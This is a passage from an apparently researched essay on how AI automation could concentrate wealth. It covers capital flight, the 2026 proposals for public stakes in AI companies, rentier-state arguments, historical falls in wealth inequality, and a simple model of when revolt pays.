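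At a return of 5 per cent, she earns $10 in the first year, so she ends it with $100 in the high-tax country and $110 in the low-tax one. At a return of 100 per cent, she earns $200 and ends the year with $100 in one and $300 in the other. In general, after t years at a return of r, the high-tax country has this fraction of her capital:

1 / [2(1 + r)^t]

| Yearly return | Time until the low-tax country has twice as much | High-tax country's share after five years |
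|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 years | 39% |
| 10% | 4 years | 31% |
| 30% | 19 months | 13% |
| 100% | 7 months | 2% |

Rapid obsolescence has the same effect even when returns are low. Suppose the investor earns only 5 per cent after depreciation, but her machines lose 30 per cent of their value each year, Albrecht's figure for cutting-edge AI hardware. If she replaces none of them in the high-tax country, that country has $70 of machines after one year and the low-tax country has $140.

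At present, factory owners have to build where they can find suitable workers. Trammell and Patel think that without that constraint, robot factories could be built in the emptiest parts of the world, and eventually in international waters or outer space, where no country has jurisdiction.

Countries could agree on a common tax, but Trammell and Patel expect this to become harder. Tax havens have small populations and therefore small economies, so other countries can punish them with little harm to themselves. If growth no longer depended on workers, a haven that attracted most of the world's capital might outgrow all the other countries combined, and those countries might not dare to impose sanctions on it. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will help governments monitor one another and keep their promises, but they call this hope tenuous.

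The example assumes that the tax depends on where the machines are. A government can instead tax its residents on what they own anywhere in the world, and the United States taxes its citizens this way wherever they live. The investor could not avoid such a tax by moving her machines. She would have to emigrate, give up her citizenship or hide what she owned, all of which are harder than building the next factory abroad.

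Trammell and Patel say that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving but would not stop capital from becoming concentrated either. They prefer to tax large inheritances. About half of what people leave to their heirs is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than taxing the living. They also consider requiring individuals to spend a minimum amount each year, as foundations already must.

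The state could also deal with capital flight by owning shares. Trammell and Ho point out that if a company moves abroad, its home country may lose the tax on its profits, but a shareholder still receives dividends. Capital flight is therefore a better argument against taxing profits than against public ownership. It would still be a problem for public ownership if founders started their next companies in a country that doesn't take half the shares.

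Owners can also stay and influence the government. Senator Bernie Sanders told reporters that AI companies were harder to negotiate with because they could spend money against their political opponents, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). If a few owners collected most of the country's income, they would have far more money and reason to influence the government.

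### What did people propose in 2026?

Sanders went furthest. On 18 June he introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which has these main terms:

- AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax of 50 per cent, in shares.
- Companies that also have other businesses would have to separate them from the AI business, so that the tax fell only on AI.
- The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, which could not sell them or use its money to bail out AI companies.
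- Congress could spend 5 per cent of the shares' average market value each year.
- Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

The fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion and could begin by paying every American more than $1,000 a year, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from the senator's office. A 5 per cent annual payout would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people.

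However, Sanders said the money would come from dividends, because the fund can't sell shares. The companies would have to pay the same dividend on the half of the stock that other shareholders own, so they would need to pay out $700 billion a year in total. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies don't yet make a profit. Large American companies typically pay dividends of only a little over 1 per cent of their market value. At 1 per cent, each person would get about $200.

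The bill has not become law. In June, Roll Call wrote that it was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. In August, the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* listed it as S. 4825 and noted that companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, so a court might have to decide whether a levy of half a company's shares is a tax or a taking.

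President Trump has discussed a more voluntary approach. In June he told reporters about ideas under which "the American public essentially becomes a partner" in AI companies, and said he would meet the companies soon. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, noted that no legal mechanism existed for this. Officials discussed putting AI shares into either "Trump Accounts", which are investment accounts for children, or a sovereign wealth fund, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. By July nobody had released any details of Trump's discussions with the industry, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

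OpenAI had already proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in an April policy document. The American Action Forum cites reports that the company could donate shares to the government to start the fund, with a reported offer of 5 per cent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that other AI companies do the same, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*.

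Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published on 18 October, commits 5 per cent of the company's shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to charities or give money directly to groups such as workers affected by AI. It cannot use the shares for lobbying or political donations.

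The announcement doesn't make clear whether each step is a 50 per cent rise in Anthropic's value from the previous step or a rise equal to 50 per cent of the baseline. Suppose the company's value rises tenfold and the board adds shares at every opportunity. Under the first reading, there would be five steps and the fund would own 15 per cent of the company. Under the second, there would be 18 steps and it would own 41 per cent.

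Anthropic says that roughly 20 per cent of its shares will go to the public good, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). That figure includes the founders' promise to donate 80 per cent of their wealth and a scheme that matches employees' donations. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that, three days after the announcement, the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or who would receive the money.

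The sums differ widely. No one has settled on a size for Trump's idea, but Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gives the example of a 2 per cent stake in a $3 trillion company. The table uses valuations of $850 billion for OpenAI, from Stan's headline, and $965 billion for Anthropic, from its May funding round.

| Proposal | Value of the stake | 5% of that value, per American | Who would control the stake |
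|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | $7 trillion | $1,030 a year | Seven commissioners |
| Axios's example of a federal stake | $60 billion | $9 a year | Not settled |
| OpenAI's reported offer | $43 billion | $6 a year | Not settled |
| Anthropic's fund, at first | $48 billion | $7 a year | Anthropic |

A gift of 5 per cent from one company would be a huge charitable donation but would not replace anybody's wages. Even ten such gifts would pay each American only about $60 or $70 a year unless the companies became far more valuable. Anthropic has also not promised to distribute its fund's money equally, or only to Americans.

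### How much control would each proposal transfer?

Trammell and Ho rank such proposals by how much control over capital they would give ordinary people. Philanthropy would give them none. A universal basic income, in which the government pays everyone cash, would give them very little, because they could influence companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate those companies.

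A sovereign wealth fund gives citizens somewhat more control, since their government can also act as a shareholder. Under universal basic capital, citizens own shares themselves, collect the dividends and cast the votes. At the extreme, Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen some valuable equipment and a "kill switch", so that people could shut off machines much as workers now go on strike. They admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and would be very dangerous if done badly.

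Anthropic's fund is closest to philanthropy, because it is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. OpenAI's proposal and Sanders's bill would both create sovereign wealth funds, but Sanders wants the fund to use its votes. In his op-ed *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he says the government should have equal representation on each company's board, so that it could block harmful decisions and push for better ones. With exactly half the votes, the government could block any proposal that needed a majority, but it would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass one.

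Shares in Trump Accounts would be a form of universal basic capital, though a weak one. The accounts hold index funds, whose managers normally vote the shares. Even if each child had a vote, one vote among tens of millions would rarely matter. Trammell and Ho recognise this problem, and say that a democratic wealth fund that voted aggressively might give citizens more control than millions of small shareholdings would.

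Anthropic's stock market listing shows how little control can come with ownership. The company sold more than 1.1 billion shares to the public at $83 each in an offering that closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). Its seven founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1 per cent of the general vote, so the other shareholders can't outvote them (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). That share has no claim on profits. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Amazon and Google each own more than 13 per cent of the company, but their shares have no vote on general matters.

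The founders don't control the board either. The general vote elects three of the seven directors. The other four are chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees appoint their own successors.

If the government bought half of Anthropic's ordinary voting shares, it would have about 25 per cent of the general vote, and the founders could still choose all three directors elected by that vote. Sanders's bill would give the government votes and board seats by law. A gift of shares might bring the public some income but no influence.

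The state could give people cash instead of capital and let them buy shares if they wanted to. Trammell and Ho argue that people might then save too little because they are used to being able to work. Widespread ownership might also protect everyone from a few very powerful owners, including people who would not have paid for that protection themselves. This second reason seems more important, because someone who spends her whole income harms mainly herself, but if nearly everybody does so, a few people end up owning all the machines.

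### Shareholder and regulator at once

Critics of these proposals worry that a government with shares in AI companies would regulate them badly. Axios notes that even a small stake gives the government a financial reason to help the companies grow, which fits Trump's preference for light regulation. Kimball (2026) argues in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that Sanders's plan would give the government both control of the companies and a motive to make sure they never fail.

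Voters' support for safety rules would depend greatly on how much of their income came from a public fund invested in AI companies. Suppose a safety regulator considers a delay that would reduce the value of those companies by 2 per cent. Sanders's fund would lose $140 billion, and if payments followed its value, each person would receive about $20 less a year. Few voters would object to losing $20 to avoid a serious risk. But if most people lived on payments from the fund, even a good rule could be very unpopular if it cut those payments by a fifth.

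The conflict already exists to some extent, because the federal government takes 21 per cent of companies' taxable profits. But that tax covers the whole economy, so the government can lose revenue from one industry without much difficulty, whereas Sanders's fund would hold only AI companies.

Banning the fund from bailing companies out might not help much, since Congress could pay for a bailout some other way. Sanders's press release says that if the shares fell in value, the companies would bear the losses, not the government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but families that had come to depend on the payments could still bear some of the loss.

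The commissioners would also have conflicting aims. Sanders says they could stop decisions that would cause widespread job losses, but replacing workers is one of the main ways AI companies could earn the profits the fund is supposed to distribute. And the fund would have less reason than other shareholders to want large AI companies to compete, because it would own half of each, and one company's gains would often be another's losses.

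The Congressional Research Service identified innovation, competition and government influence as the trade-offs of public stakes in AI, according to PYMNTS's *Congress Weighs Public Stake in AI's Potential Wealth Boom*. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that critics overlook the civic benefits of such stakes. Citizens who owned part of an industry might, for example, pay more attention to how it behaved.

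Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may be offering shares because they want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. If so, a 5 per cent stake could be a low price for the government's goodwill.

A government also can't choose who will control its shares after the next election. In October 2026, progressives were already considering how to use the Trump administration's stakes in companies for their own goals, according to *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026).

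### Would governments stop needing their people?

A rentier state lives on income from a resource, such as oil, and so depends little on taxing its people's work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could put every government in this position. Governments and companies now have a selfish reason to educate people and keep them healthy, because productive people pay taxes and generate profits. If machines earned nearly all the income, that reason would disappear.

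Suppose schooling costs $150,000 per child and raises the tax each child later pays by $400,000. Even a government that cared only about money would build schools. If nobody could earn a wage, the extra tax would be zero, and children would depend on the government's goodwill. Drago and Laine want to prevent AI disasters without centralising control, spread AI tools that keep people economically useful, and strengthen democratic institutions before workers lose their bargaining power.

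The evidence from oil producers partly supports them. The political scientist Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that their governments could keep taxes low, buy support, and pay for strong security forces.

But oil might not have been the cause. Bad government may leave a country with few other industries, which would make it look dependent on oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) tried to avoid this problem by following individual countries over long periods, in some cases from as early as 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as their resource income grew, and some of their results linked higher resource income to more democracy.

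Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) re-examined those data and found that oil did hinder democracy, but only from about the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies owned much of the oil in developing countries and kept a large part of the profits. Governments then nationalised the industry and began to collect the money themselves.

If Andersen and Ross are right, the harm came more from the state getting the income than from having a valuable resource. That is awkward for supporters of public ownership, but the effect may not carry over to the United States, because most of the governments that took over the oil were already authoritarian. In those countries, nationalisation strengthened rulers whom voters could not remove.

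AI also differs from oil in that owners can build data centres elsewhere, which could make things better or worse. A government that depended on taxing data centres would be a rentier state only while their owners chose to stay, so it would have to please them even if it could ignore everyone else.

### Norway and Alaska

Norway found its oil in 1969 and remained one of the most democratic countries in the world. Sanders uses Norway as a model for the fund he proposes, and says that its wealth fund is now worth more than $2 trillion. That is about $350,000 per Norwegian, compared with about $20,000 per American in his proposed fund.

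Norway was a stable democracy with a competent civil service before it had any oil money. Its fund also avoids most of the conflicts of interest in Sanders's plan. It invests only outside Norway and owns small stakes in thousands of companies, so Norwegian regulators have little effect on its value. Sanders's fund would own a 50% stake in each of a few companies that the US government also regulates.

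Alaska set up its fund in 1976 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Trammell and Ho note that Norway's fund pays for public services, whereas Alaska's distributes cash. The Alaskan dividend is popular but not secure. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half to reduce a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but does not guarantee residents the income.

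Norway and Alaska show that a democracy can receive a great deal of unearned income and stay democratic, at least while its people also earn their own. Neither has tested what Drago and Laine are worried about. Most Norwegians work and pay high taxes, so their government still needs them. Alaskans can earn a living without the dividend, or move to another state.

### The public or a few officials?

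In his press release, Sanders complains that fewer than a dozen "Big Tech oligarchs" will decide the future of AI, but his own commission would have seven members. They would be easier to hold to account than company founders because elected politicians would choose them, and Sanders says their decisions would be accountable to the public. But they would vote half the shares of every large AI company, while the present owners mostly control one company each. If a president managed to fill the commission with loyalists, controlling it would be far more useful than controlling any single company.

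Citizens may also find it hard to defend their payments once nobody needs their work. Trammell and Ho describe the common view that democracy and the welfare state grew up because industry needed healthy, literate workers, who could also organise and strike. If that is right, voting rights might not last long once citizens lose their economic power. A government with obedient AI forces might also have less to fear from protests.

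Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic. Rich countries already support many people whose labour they don't consider valuable, including disabled people and above all the elderly. If a rich person cheats on her taxes, other people's taxes pay for the courts that pursue her. The same arrangement could continue to support people without jobs. This is a fair point, but the elderly are an easier case because they vote in large numbers and most younger people expect to be old one day. Robot owners don't expect to lose their capital, unless wealth is much less secure than they hope.

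Trammell and Patel also question whether power has to come from being needed for production. People can have power because they could cause destruction, and AI might give many more people that ability, for instance by helping them make biological weapons. They suggest that society could deliberately preserve enough power for ordinary people to demand a say. They compare this to how people who stopped doing physical work had to start going to the gym to stay fit, rather than return to the fields. They hope for a kind of power that doesn't put the whole world at risk, but nobody has designed one yet.

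More ordinary safeguards would help in the meantime. A constitution could guarantee the payments as well as the capital, whereas Alaska's protects only the capital. Citizens could elect the commissioners directly, or several independent funds could divide the shares so that no single board controlled them all. The government could also give people the shares outright and let them choose who votes on their behalf. These measures would make it harder for a few officials to treat public property as their own, provided that the courts and the police still enforced them.

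## What has reduced concentrated wealth in the past?

Just before the First World War, the richest 1 per cent of adults in England and Wales owned about 69 per cent of all private wealth. By 1980 the richest 1 per cent in Britain owned about 19 per cent. France and Sweden saw similar falls, and none of the three countries abolished private property. Historians and economists disagree about the causes. Some of the causes they suggest depended on valuable workers or large armies, so they might not operate in an economy run by machines.

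### Two centuries of wealth shares

Each cell gives the percentage of private wealth held by the richest 1 per cent, then by the richest 10 per cent.

| | Britain | France | Sweden | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 1800 | 55 / 83 (1810) | 46 / 80 (1810) | 48 / 86 (1800) | 17 / 59 (1774) |
| Before the First World War | 69 / 92 (1911) | 61 / 89 (1910) | 54 / 86 (1908) | 26 / 72 (1890) |
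| Mid-century | 34 / 72 (1960) | 33 / 73 (1950) | 33 / 77 (1950) | 32 / 65 (1962) |
| Around 1980 | 19 / 50 (1980) | 22 / 62 (1980) | 17 / 55 (1978) | 34 / 69 (1983) |
| After 2000 | 21 / 53 (2003) | 24 / 62 (2010) | 19 / 57 (2007) | 35 / 75 (2010) |

The British and French figures come mostly from estates left at death. The dead are older on average than the living, so researchers usually weight each estate by the inverse of the death rate. If one in 50 men of a certain age dies in a year, each estate left by a man of that age is counted 50 times. For nineteenth-century France, Thomas Piketty, Gilles Postel-Vinay and Jean-Laurent Rosenthal collected every estate tax return filed in Paris in one year of each decade, then scaled the results to the whole country. The Swedish series relies mainly on wealth tax records. The American series combines old probate records and estate tax returns with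 household surveys, which supply all the figures from 1962 on.

These series have serious flaws. The American figure for 1774 covers only free households and counts enslaved people as their owners' wealth. In Britain, the top 1 per cent's share appears to drop from 41 to 34 per cent between 1959 and 1960, when the tax authority changed its methods. In American estate records, the top 1 per cent's share was 21 per cent in 2000, while in the household survey it was 33 per cent a year later. Researchers who use different American data therefore disagree about how much concentration has risen since 1980.

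*Wealth and History* (Waldenström, 2021) extends several of the series to 2019. The top 1 per cent's share of wealth has stayed between 20 and 30 per cent in Europe, but has risen to almost 40 per cent in the United States on the highest estimates. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* gives lower figures for the United States, with a share of 31.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. Adding the share of the next 9 per cent, from the Federal Reserve's *Net Worth Held by the 90th to 99th Wealth Percentiles*, brings the top tenth's share in that quarter to about 68 per cent.

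Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) called the 31.7 per cent figure the highest since the Second World War. That is doubtful, because the Federal Reserve's series starts in 1989 and the survey series in the table reached 34 per cent in 1983.

The top 1 per cent's share also depends on what counts as wealth. Including the value of future state pensions and other social insurance lowers it from 35 to 20 per cent in the United States and from 20 to 10 per cent in Sweden. Adding money hidden in tax havens raises the Swedish share by about 4 percentage points. The long decline remains after either adjustment.

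### Three explanations

In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that only four things have ever greatly reduced inequality: mass war, revolution, state collapse, and plague. The Black Death reached Europe in 1347 and killed perhaps a third of the population but left the fields and tools intact. Workers became scarce, and real wages in England roughly doubled over the following century. Tax registers from northern Italy suggest that the richest tenth's share of all wealth fell by 15 to 20 percentage points.

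State collapse can ruin rich families because they depend on the state for offices and protection, and so have the most to lose when it fails. Scheidel's examples include the end of the Tang dynasty in China around 900, when rebels and warlords killed much of the old aristocracy. But collapse does not always ruin the elite. In *People versus Places*, Shiue and Keller (2025) find that elite families kept their status after the Ming dynasty fell in the seventeenth century, even though the most heavily damaged regions suffered for a long time. Families that had seen more destruction turned towards careers in the civil service, which they could enter by examination.

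Piketty agrees with Scheidel that the two world wars were important but gives policy a larger role. He argues that war and the Great Depression cut the income from large fortunes, although bombs and shells did only a small part of the damage. Steep taxes on income and inheritance, rent controls and nationalisation then stopped the fortunes from recovering. After 1980, governments reversed many of these policies and inequality rose again. Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman (2017), in *From Soviets to Oligarchs*, add that the Russian Revolution helped persuade Western elites to accept changes they had refused until the First World War.

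Political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage explain why mass war in particular led to high taxes. Governments conscripted millions of mostly poor young men to fight, while factory owners profited from the war. Voters and politicians argued that if the state could conscript men, it should conscript wealth too.

Waldenström puts more weight on the wealth that ordinary families gained. Around 1900, most private wealth was in farms, estates and businesses owned by rich people. Schooling, labour rights and rising wages then let ordinary families take out mortgages and save for retirement. Housing and pension funds grew from about a quarter of private wealth in 1950 to about three quarters now.

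Waldenström (2024) develops this argument in the book *Richer and More Equal*. According to a review from the Independent Institute, the book finds that people in the West are nearly ten times richer than a century ago. If average wealth rose tenfold while the share of the top 1 per cent fell from 60 to 24 per cent, the average fortune in the top 1 per cent would still have quadrupled, and everyone else's average wealth would have become 19 times as large. On these numbers, the top 1 per cent's share fell because other people's wealth grew faster.

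Piketty could accept all this arithmetic and ask whether taxes explain why the top fortunes grew only fourfold while total wealth grew tenfold.

### What would tell them apart?

The spread of housing and pensions among ordinary families can't explain most of the fall in the French top share between 1910 and 1980, because about 70 per cent of that fall had happened by 1950, when housing and pensions were still a fairly small part of wealth. Waldenström replies that the first people to catch up were well-paid employees just below the top. This fits the Swedish data, in which the share of the top 1 per cent fell by 21 percentage points between 1908 and 1950, while the share of the next 4 per cent rose from 22 to 28 per cent.

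Sweden stayed out of both world wars, yet its top share fell from 50 to 33 per cent between 1930 and 1950. Bombing can't have caused that fall, but taxes might have, because Sweden raised them during the Second World War and kept them high afterwards. The collapse of Ivar Kreuger's business empire in 1932 also wiped out some large fortunes.

Switzerland was also neutral, but its top share fell only from 42 per cent in 1915 to 35 per cent in 1997. Supporters of Piketty can point to Switzerland's low taxes on wealth. But Switzerland also has one of the lowest rates of home ownership in Europe, so Waldenström's theory would predict a small fall too. The comparison between Sweden and Switzerland is therefore evidence against physical destruction as the main cause, but it doesn't settle whether the cause was taxes or home ownership.

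It is also unclear how much wealth existed before the wars. Piketty and Gabriel Zucman estimated that private wealth in Europe before 1914 was worth six to eight years of national income. Newer estimates, collected by Waldenström, put it at about five. British wealth had appeared to fall by more than three years' income between 1913 and 1920, but Jakob Madsen noticed that the data source changes in 1920. If he is right, much of the wealth that Britain seemed to lose in the war never existed. The wars still had a large and lasting effect on total wealth in France and perhaps Germany.

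Comparisons within a country can better isolate the effect of destruction. Waldenström cites a study of northern England by Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Parker Whitfill, which found that bombing in the Second World War reduced wealth inequality and increased support for the Labour Party. Destruction can therefore reduce inequality partly by changing politics, which makes its effect harder to separate from that of policy.

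The best test of the tax explanation is what happens when a country removes the taxes. Sweden abolished its inheritance tax in 2004 and its wealth tax in 2007. If those taxes had been holding down large fortunes, concentration should have risen. But the richest tenth's share of wealth fell from 67 per cent in 1999 to 57 per cent in 2020, mainly because pension savings grew, according to Waldenström's *Rising Gaps, Falling Inequality*. (The 1999 figure is higher than in the older Swedish series because the new data cover different assets.) This is good evidence for Waldenström's view, though 13 years is a short time for dynasties to form. The gap between rich and middling Swedes still widened in money terms, and growing business wealth at the top partly offset the fall in concentration.

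War and taxation probably explain much of the decline in wealth concentration before 1950 in the countries that fought, and the spread of home ownership and pensions explains more of it afterwards. Nobody has yet found a way to measure how large the old fortunes would have become untaxed.

### What three revolutions did to property

**France.** In November 1789 the National Assembly took over the property of the Catholic Church, and local officials soon began to auction it. In 1792 the state also confiscated the estates of émigrés (nobles and others who had fled abroad). Up to a tenth of French land changed hands. Buyers needed money, so much of the land went to townspeople and prosperous farmers. Theresa Finley, Raphaël Franck and Noel Johnson (2021) find that districts with more Church land to auction ended up with more unequal landholding and more productive farms.

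The new owners kept what they had bought. Napoleon got the Pope to accept the sales in 1801, and the restored monarchy guaranteed them in 1814. In 1825 the government compensated the émigrés for their lost land with bonds worth nearly a billion francs, paid for by taxpayers.

The French Revolution did little to reduce concentration in the long run. The top 1 per cent owned 46 per cent of French wealth in 1810 and 61 per cent a century later, despite laws that made parents divide most of their property among their children. Over the nineteenth century, however, aristocrats fell from about 40 per cent of the richest Parisians to about 10 per cent, as industrial and financial fortunes overtook landed ones.

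**Russia.** The Bolsheviks went much further than the French. They abolished private ownership of land in 1917, nationalised the banks and large factories, and paid the owners nothing. Novokmet and colleagues trace the effect on incomes, since the data on wealth are too poor for a long series:

| Russia | Share of the top 10% | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1905 | 45–50% | Just under 20% |
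| Soviet period | 20–25% | 4–5% |
| Since the late 1990s | 45–50% | 16–26% |

The figures for 1905 come from officials' projections for an income tax that the tsar's government never introduced. The Soviet figures leave out special shops, holiday homes and other privileges of the elite, so they exaggerate how equally people lived. Even so, the change was very large and lasted about 70 years.

It then reversed within about five years. Between 1991 and 1995, the government transferred most state companies to private owners, partly by giving citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares. Hardly anyone knew what the vouchers were worth. Meanwhile, prices rose almost 5,000-fold between 1990 and 1996, which wiped out people's savings. The share of income received by the poorest half of Russians fell from about 30 per cent to less than 10 per cent over the same period.

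Ordinary families did gain one valuable asset, because tenants could take ownership of their flats for free, but most of the industrial wealth went elsewhere. Novokmet and colleagues calculate that Russia ran a trade surplus of almost 10 per cent of national income a year from 1993 to 2015, mostly thanks to oil and gas. Norway used surpluses of about the same size to build its sovereign wealth fund. Russia's official net foreign assets in 2015 were only about a quarter of a year's national income, while rich Russians held roughly three times as much in offshore accounts.

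Other formerly communist countries sold their state property more slowly, and inequality rose less in them than in Russia. Who became rich after communism therefore depended much more on the method of privatisation than on earlier public ownership, and a few officials and their associates greatly influenced that method.

**China.** In the 1940s the Communist Party carried out land reform in the areas it controlled, and from 1950 it extended the reform to the rest of the country. Party workers sorted villagers into classes, organised meetings at which tenants denounced their landlords, and gave more than 40 per cent of the farmland to poorer households. Villagers and officials killed hundreds of thousands of landlords, and possibly more than a million. By the end of 1956 the state had moved almost all peasants into collective farms. Families regained control of plots only around 1980, when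 they received the right to use the land but not to own it.

In *Persistence Through Revolutions* (2020), Alberto Alesina and colleagues found that China's Communist revolution and the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976 largely removed the old elite's advantages for a generation. But the grandchildren of landlords and rich peasants now earn 16 per cent more than other people and have 11 per cent more years of schooling. Alesina and colleagues think this is because families passed on skills and values, and because networks of relatives survived.

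An income advantage of 16 per cent is small compared with the gap between a landlord and a landless labourer, so the old fortunes did disappear. The families that had held them came to earn more than others again, but did not regain those fortunes. China's new fortunes came mostly from the market reforms. Private wealth in the country rose from about one year of national income in 1980 to five years' by 2015.

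Former slaveholding families in the American South recovered even more fully. Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson (2021) compared white families that had been equally rich in 1860 but had owned different numbers of slaves. Emancipation cost the larger slaveholders much more of their wealth. By 1900 their sons had almost caught up with the sons of the other families, and by 1940 their grandsons had caught up completely. Marriage and connections to other elite families seem to have helped them more than skills did.

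### Japan's reforms under occupation

Japan redistributed land on a similar scale to China, but by law and with very little bloodshed. In 1945 tenants farmed about 46 per cent of the country's cultivated land. That year the Japanese parliament passed a reform that would have let landlords keep up to about five hectares of rented land, but the American occupation authorities rejected it as too weak. Under a second law, passed in October 1946, the government bought all the land of absentee landlords and any land above about one hectare that resident landlords rented out, then sold it to the tenants. By 1950 the share farmed by tenants had fallen to about 10 per cent.

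The landlords received compensation at fixed prices, but high inflation soon left the payments worth very little. A one-off capital levy applied to other kinds of wealth, at rates that rose from 25 per cent on fortunes above 100,000 yen to 90 per cent on the part above 15 million yen. The occupation also broke up the zaibatsu, family-controlled conglomerates such as Mitsui and Mitsubishi, and sold their shares to the public.

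Most of the fall in top incomes came before these reforms. Chiaki Moriguchi and Emmanuel Saez found that the share of income going to the richest 1 per cent dropped from about 20 per cent in 1938 to about 6 per cent in 1945 because of wartime controls, inflation and destruction. The reforms are a plausible reason that the share stayed low for decades after the war. Strict limits on owning and renting farmland also stopped landlords from buying their estates back.

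Japan is the best example of a country taking most of its landlords' property without a revolution. But it did so just after losing the Second World War, when an occupying army could overrule the landlords' allies in parliament. Scheidel attributes the reforms to mass war, which seems right.

### Which of these forces could work without workers?

Most of what reduced inequality in the past did so by making workers more expensive or by making governments depend on them.

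| Force | Did it need valuable workers or mass armies? | Could it work under full automation? |
|---|---|---|
| Plague | Yes, because it raised wages | No |
| Mass war | Yes, both | Only through destruction |
| Home ownership and pensions | Yes, people paid for them out of wages | Only if people received assets some other way |
| Peacetime taxation | Not directly | Yes, if voters still controlled the government |
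| State collapse | No | Only if owners couldn't protect themselves |
| Revolution | Usually to win power, but not to redistribute property | Depends on who could win |
| Reform by an occupying power | Yes, to win the war first | Yes, if the stronger side wanted it |

If a plague killed half the population of a fully automated country, the machines would produce as much as before, and the survivors without capital would have no scarce labour to sell. Surviving owners would inherit the dead owners' shares, so ownership could become more concentrated.

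A war could still destroy data centres and robot factories, and might make a government desperate enough to tax their owners heavily. But a state that fought with machines would have no conscripts, which would greatly weaken the argument that the rich should pay higher taxes because others have to fight. Scheidel thinks advanced weapons have already made mass armies unlikely to return.

Waldenström's explanation is the most encouraging for a country that wants to avoid violence, but it depends heavily on people earning wages. A family without a wage can't get a mortgage or pay into a pension. Existing savings might still keep wealth spread out to some extent. Pension funds own company shares and would gain if those companies owned the robots, but houses could become a small part of total wealth, as farmland did after industrialisation. If people no longer earned wages, a government that wanted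 to spread ownership again would have to hand out shares directly, as in proposals for universal basic capital.

Taxation is the most likely of these forces to survive automation, because a tax office needs legal power and information rather than the taxpayers' labour. But voters might no longer be able to make the government use taxation this way. Many of the highest tax rates of the twentieth century date from wars in which governments badly needed their people.

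Automation could also make redistribution last much longer than it did in the past. The grandchildren of Chinese landlords recovered partly through education and well-paid work, and Ming families did so through the civil service. If nobody could earn a living from their skills, an owner who lost everything could rely only on connections. A seizure by a small group might also last longer, because the families it dispossessed would have no wages to rebuild from.

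## Would concentrated wealth lead to revolution, and could one succeed?

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built the best-known model of when people without political power rise up against a rich elite. Acemoglu (2026), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, a set of lecture slides, presents a simple version. The elite receive a share θ of national income, and the citizens, meaning everyone else, divide the remaining 1 − θ. A revolt permanently destroys a fraction μ of what the economy can produce. The citizens then divide whatever is left, and the elite get nothing. Revolt therefore pays when

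1 − μ > 1 − θ, which simplifies to θ > μ.

If a revolt would destroy 60 per cent of output, the citizens gain from it only when the elite receive more than 60 per cent of income.

### How good would the odds have to be?

Acemoglu assumes that every revolt succeeds, which would be a strange assumption about a country with robot soldiers. A simple extension, which is not part of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, adds a probability of success, p, and supposes that citizens who lose end up with nothing. Revolt then pays when

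p(1 − μ) > 1 − θ.

Suppose the elite receive 95 per cent of income and a revolt would destroy 60 per cent of output. The citizens have 5 per cent now and would have the remaining 40 per cent if they won, so revolting would make them better off on average if their chance of winning is above 5/40, or 12.5 per cent.

| Elite's share of income | Chance of success needed if revolt destroys 60% of output | Chance needed if it destroys 90% |
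|---|---|---|
| 50% | Revolt never pays | Revolt never pays |
| 80% | 50% | Revolt never pays |
| 90% | 25% | Revolt never pays |
| 95% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 99% | 2.5% | 10% |

Automation would increase the motive for revolt by raising the elite's share. It could also make a revolt more damaging. If the machines accepted commands only from their registered owners, victorious rebels might capture factories they couldn't run. And automation could make a revolt much less likely to succeed.

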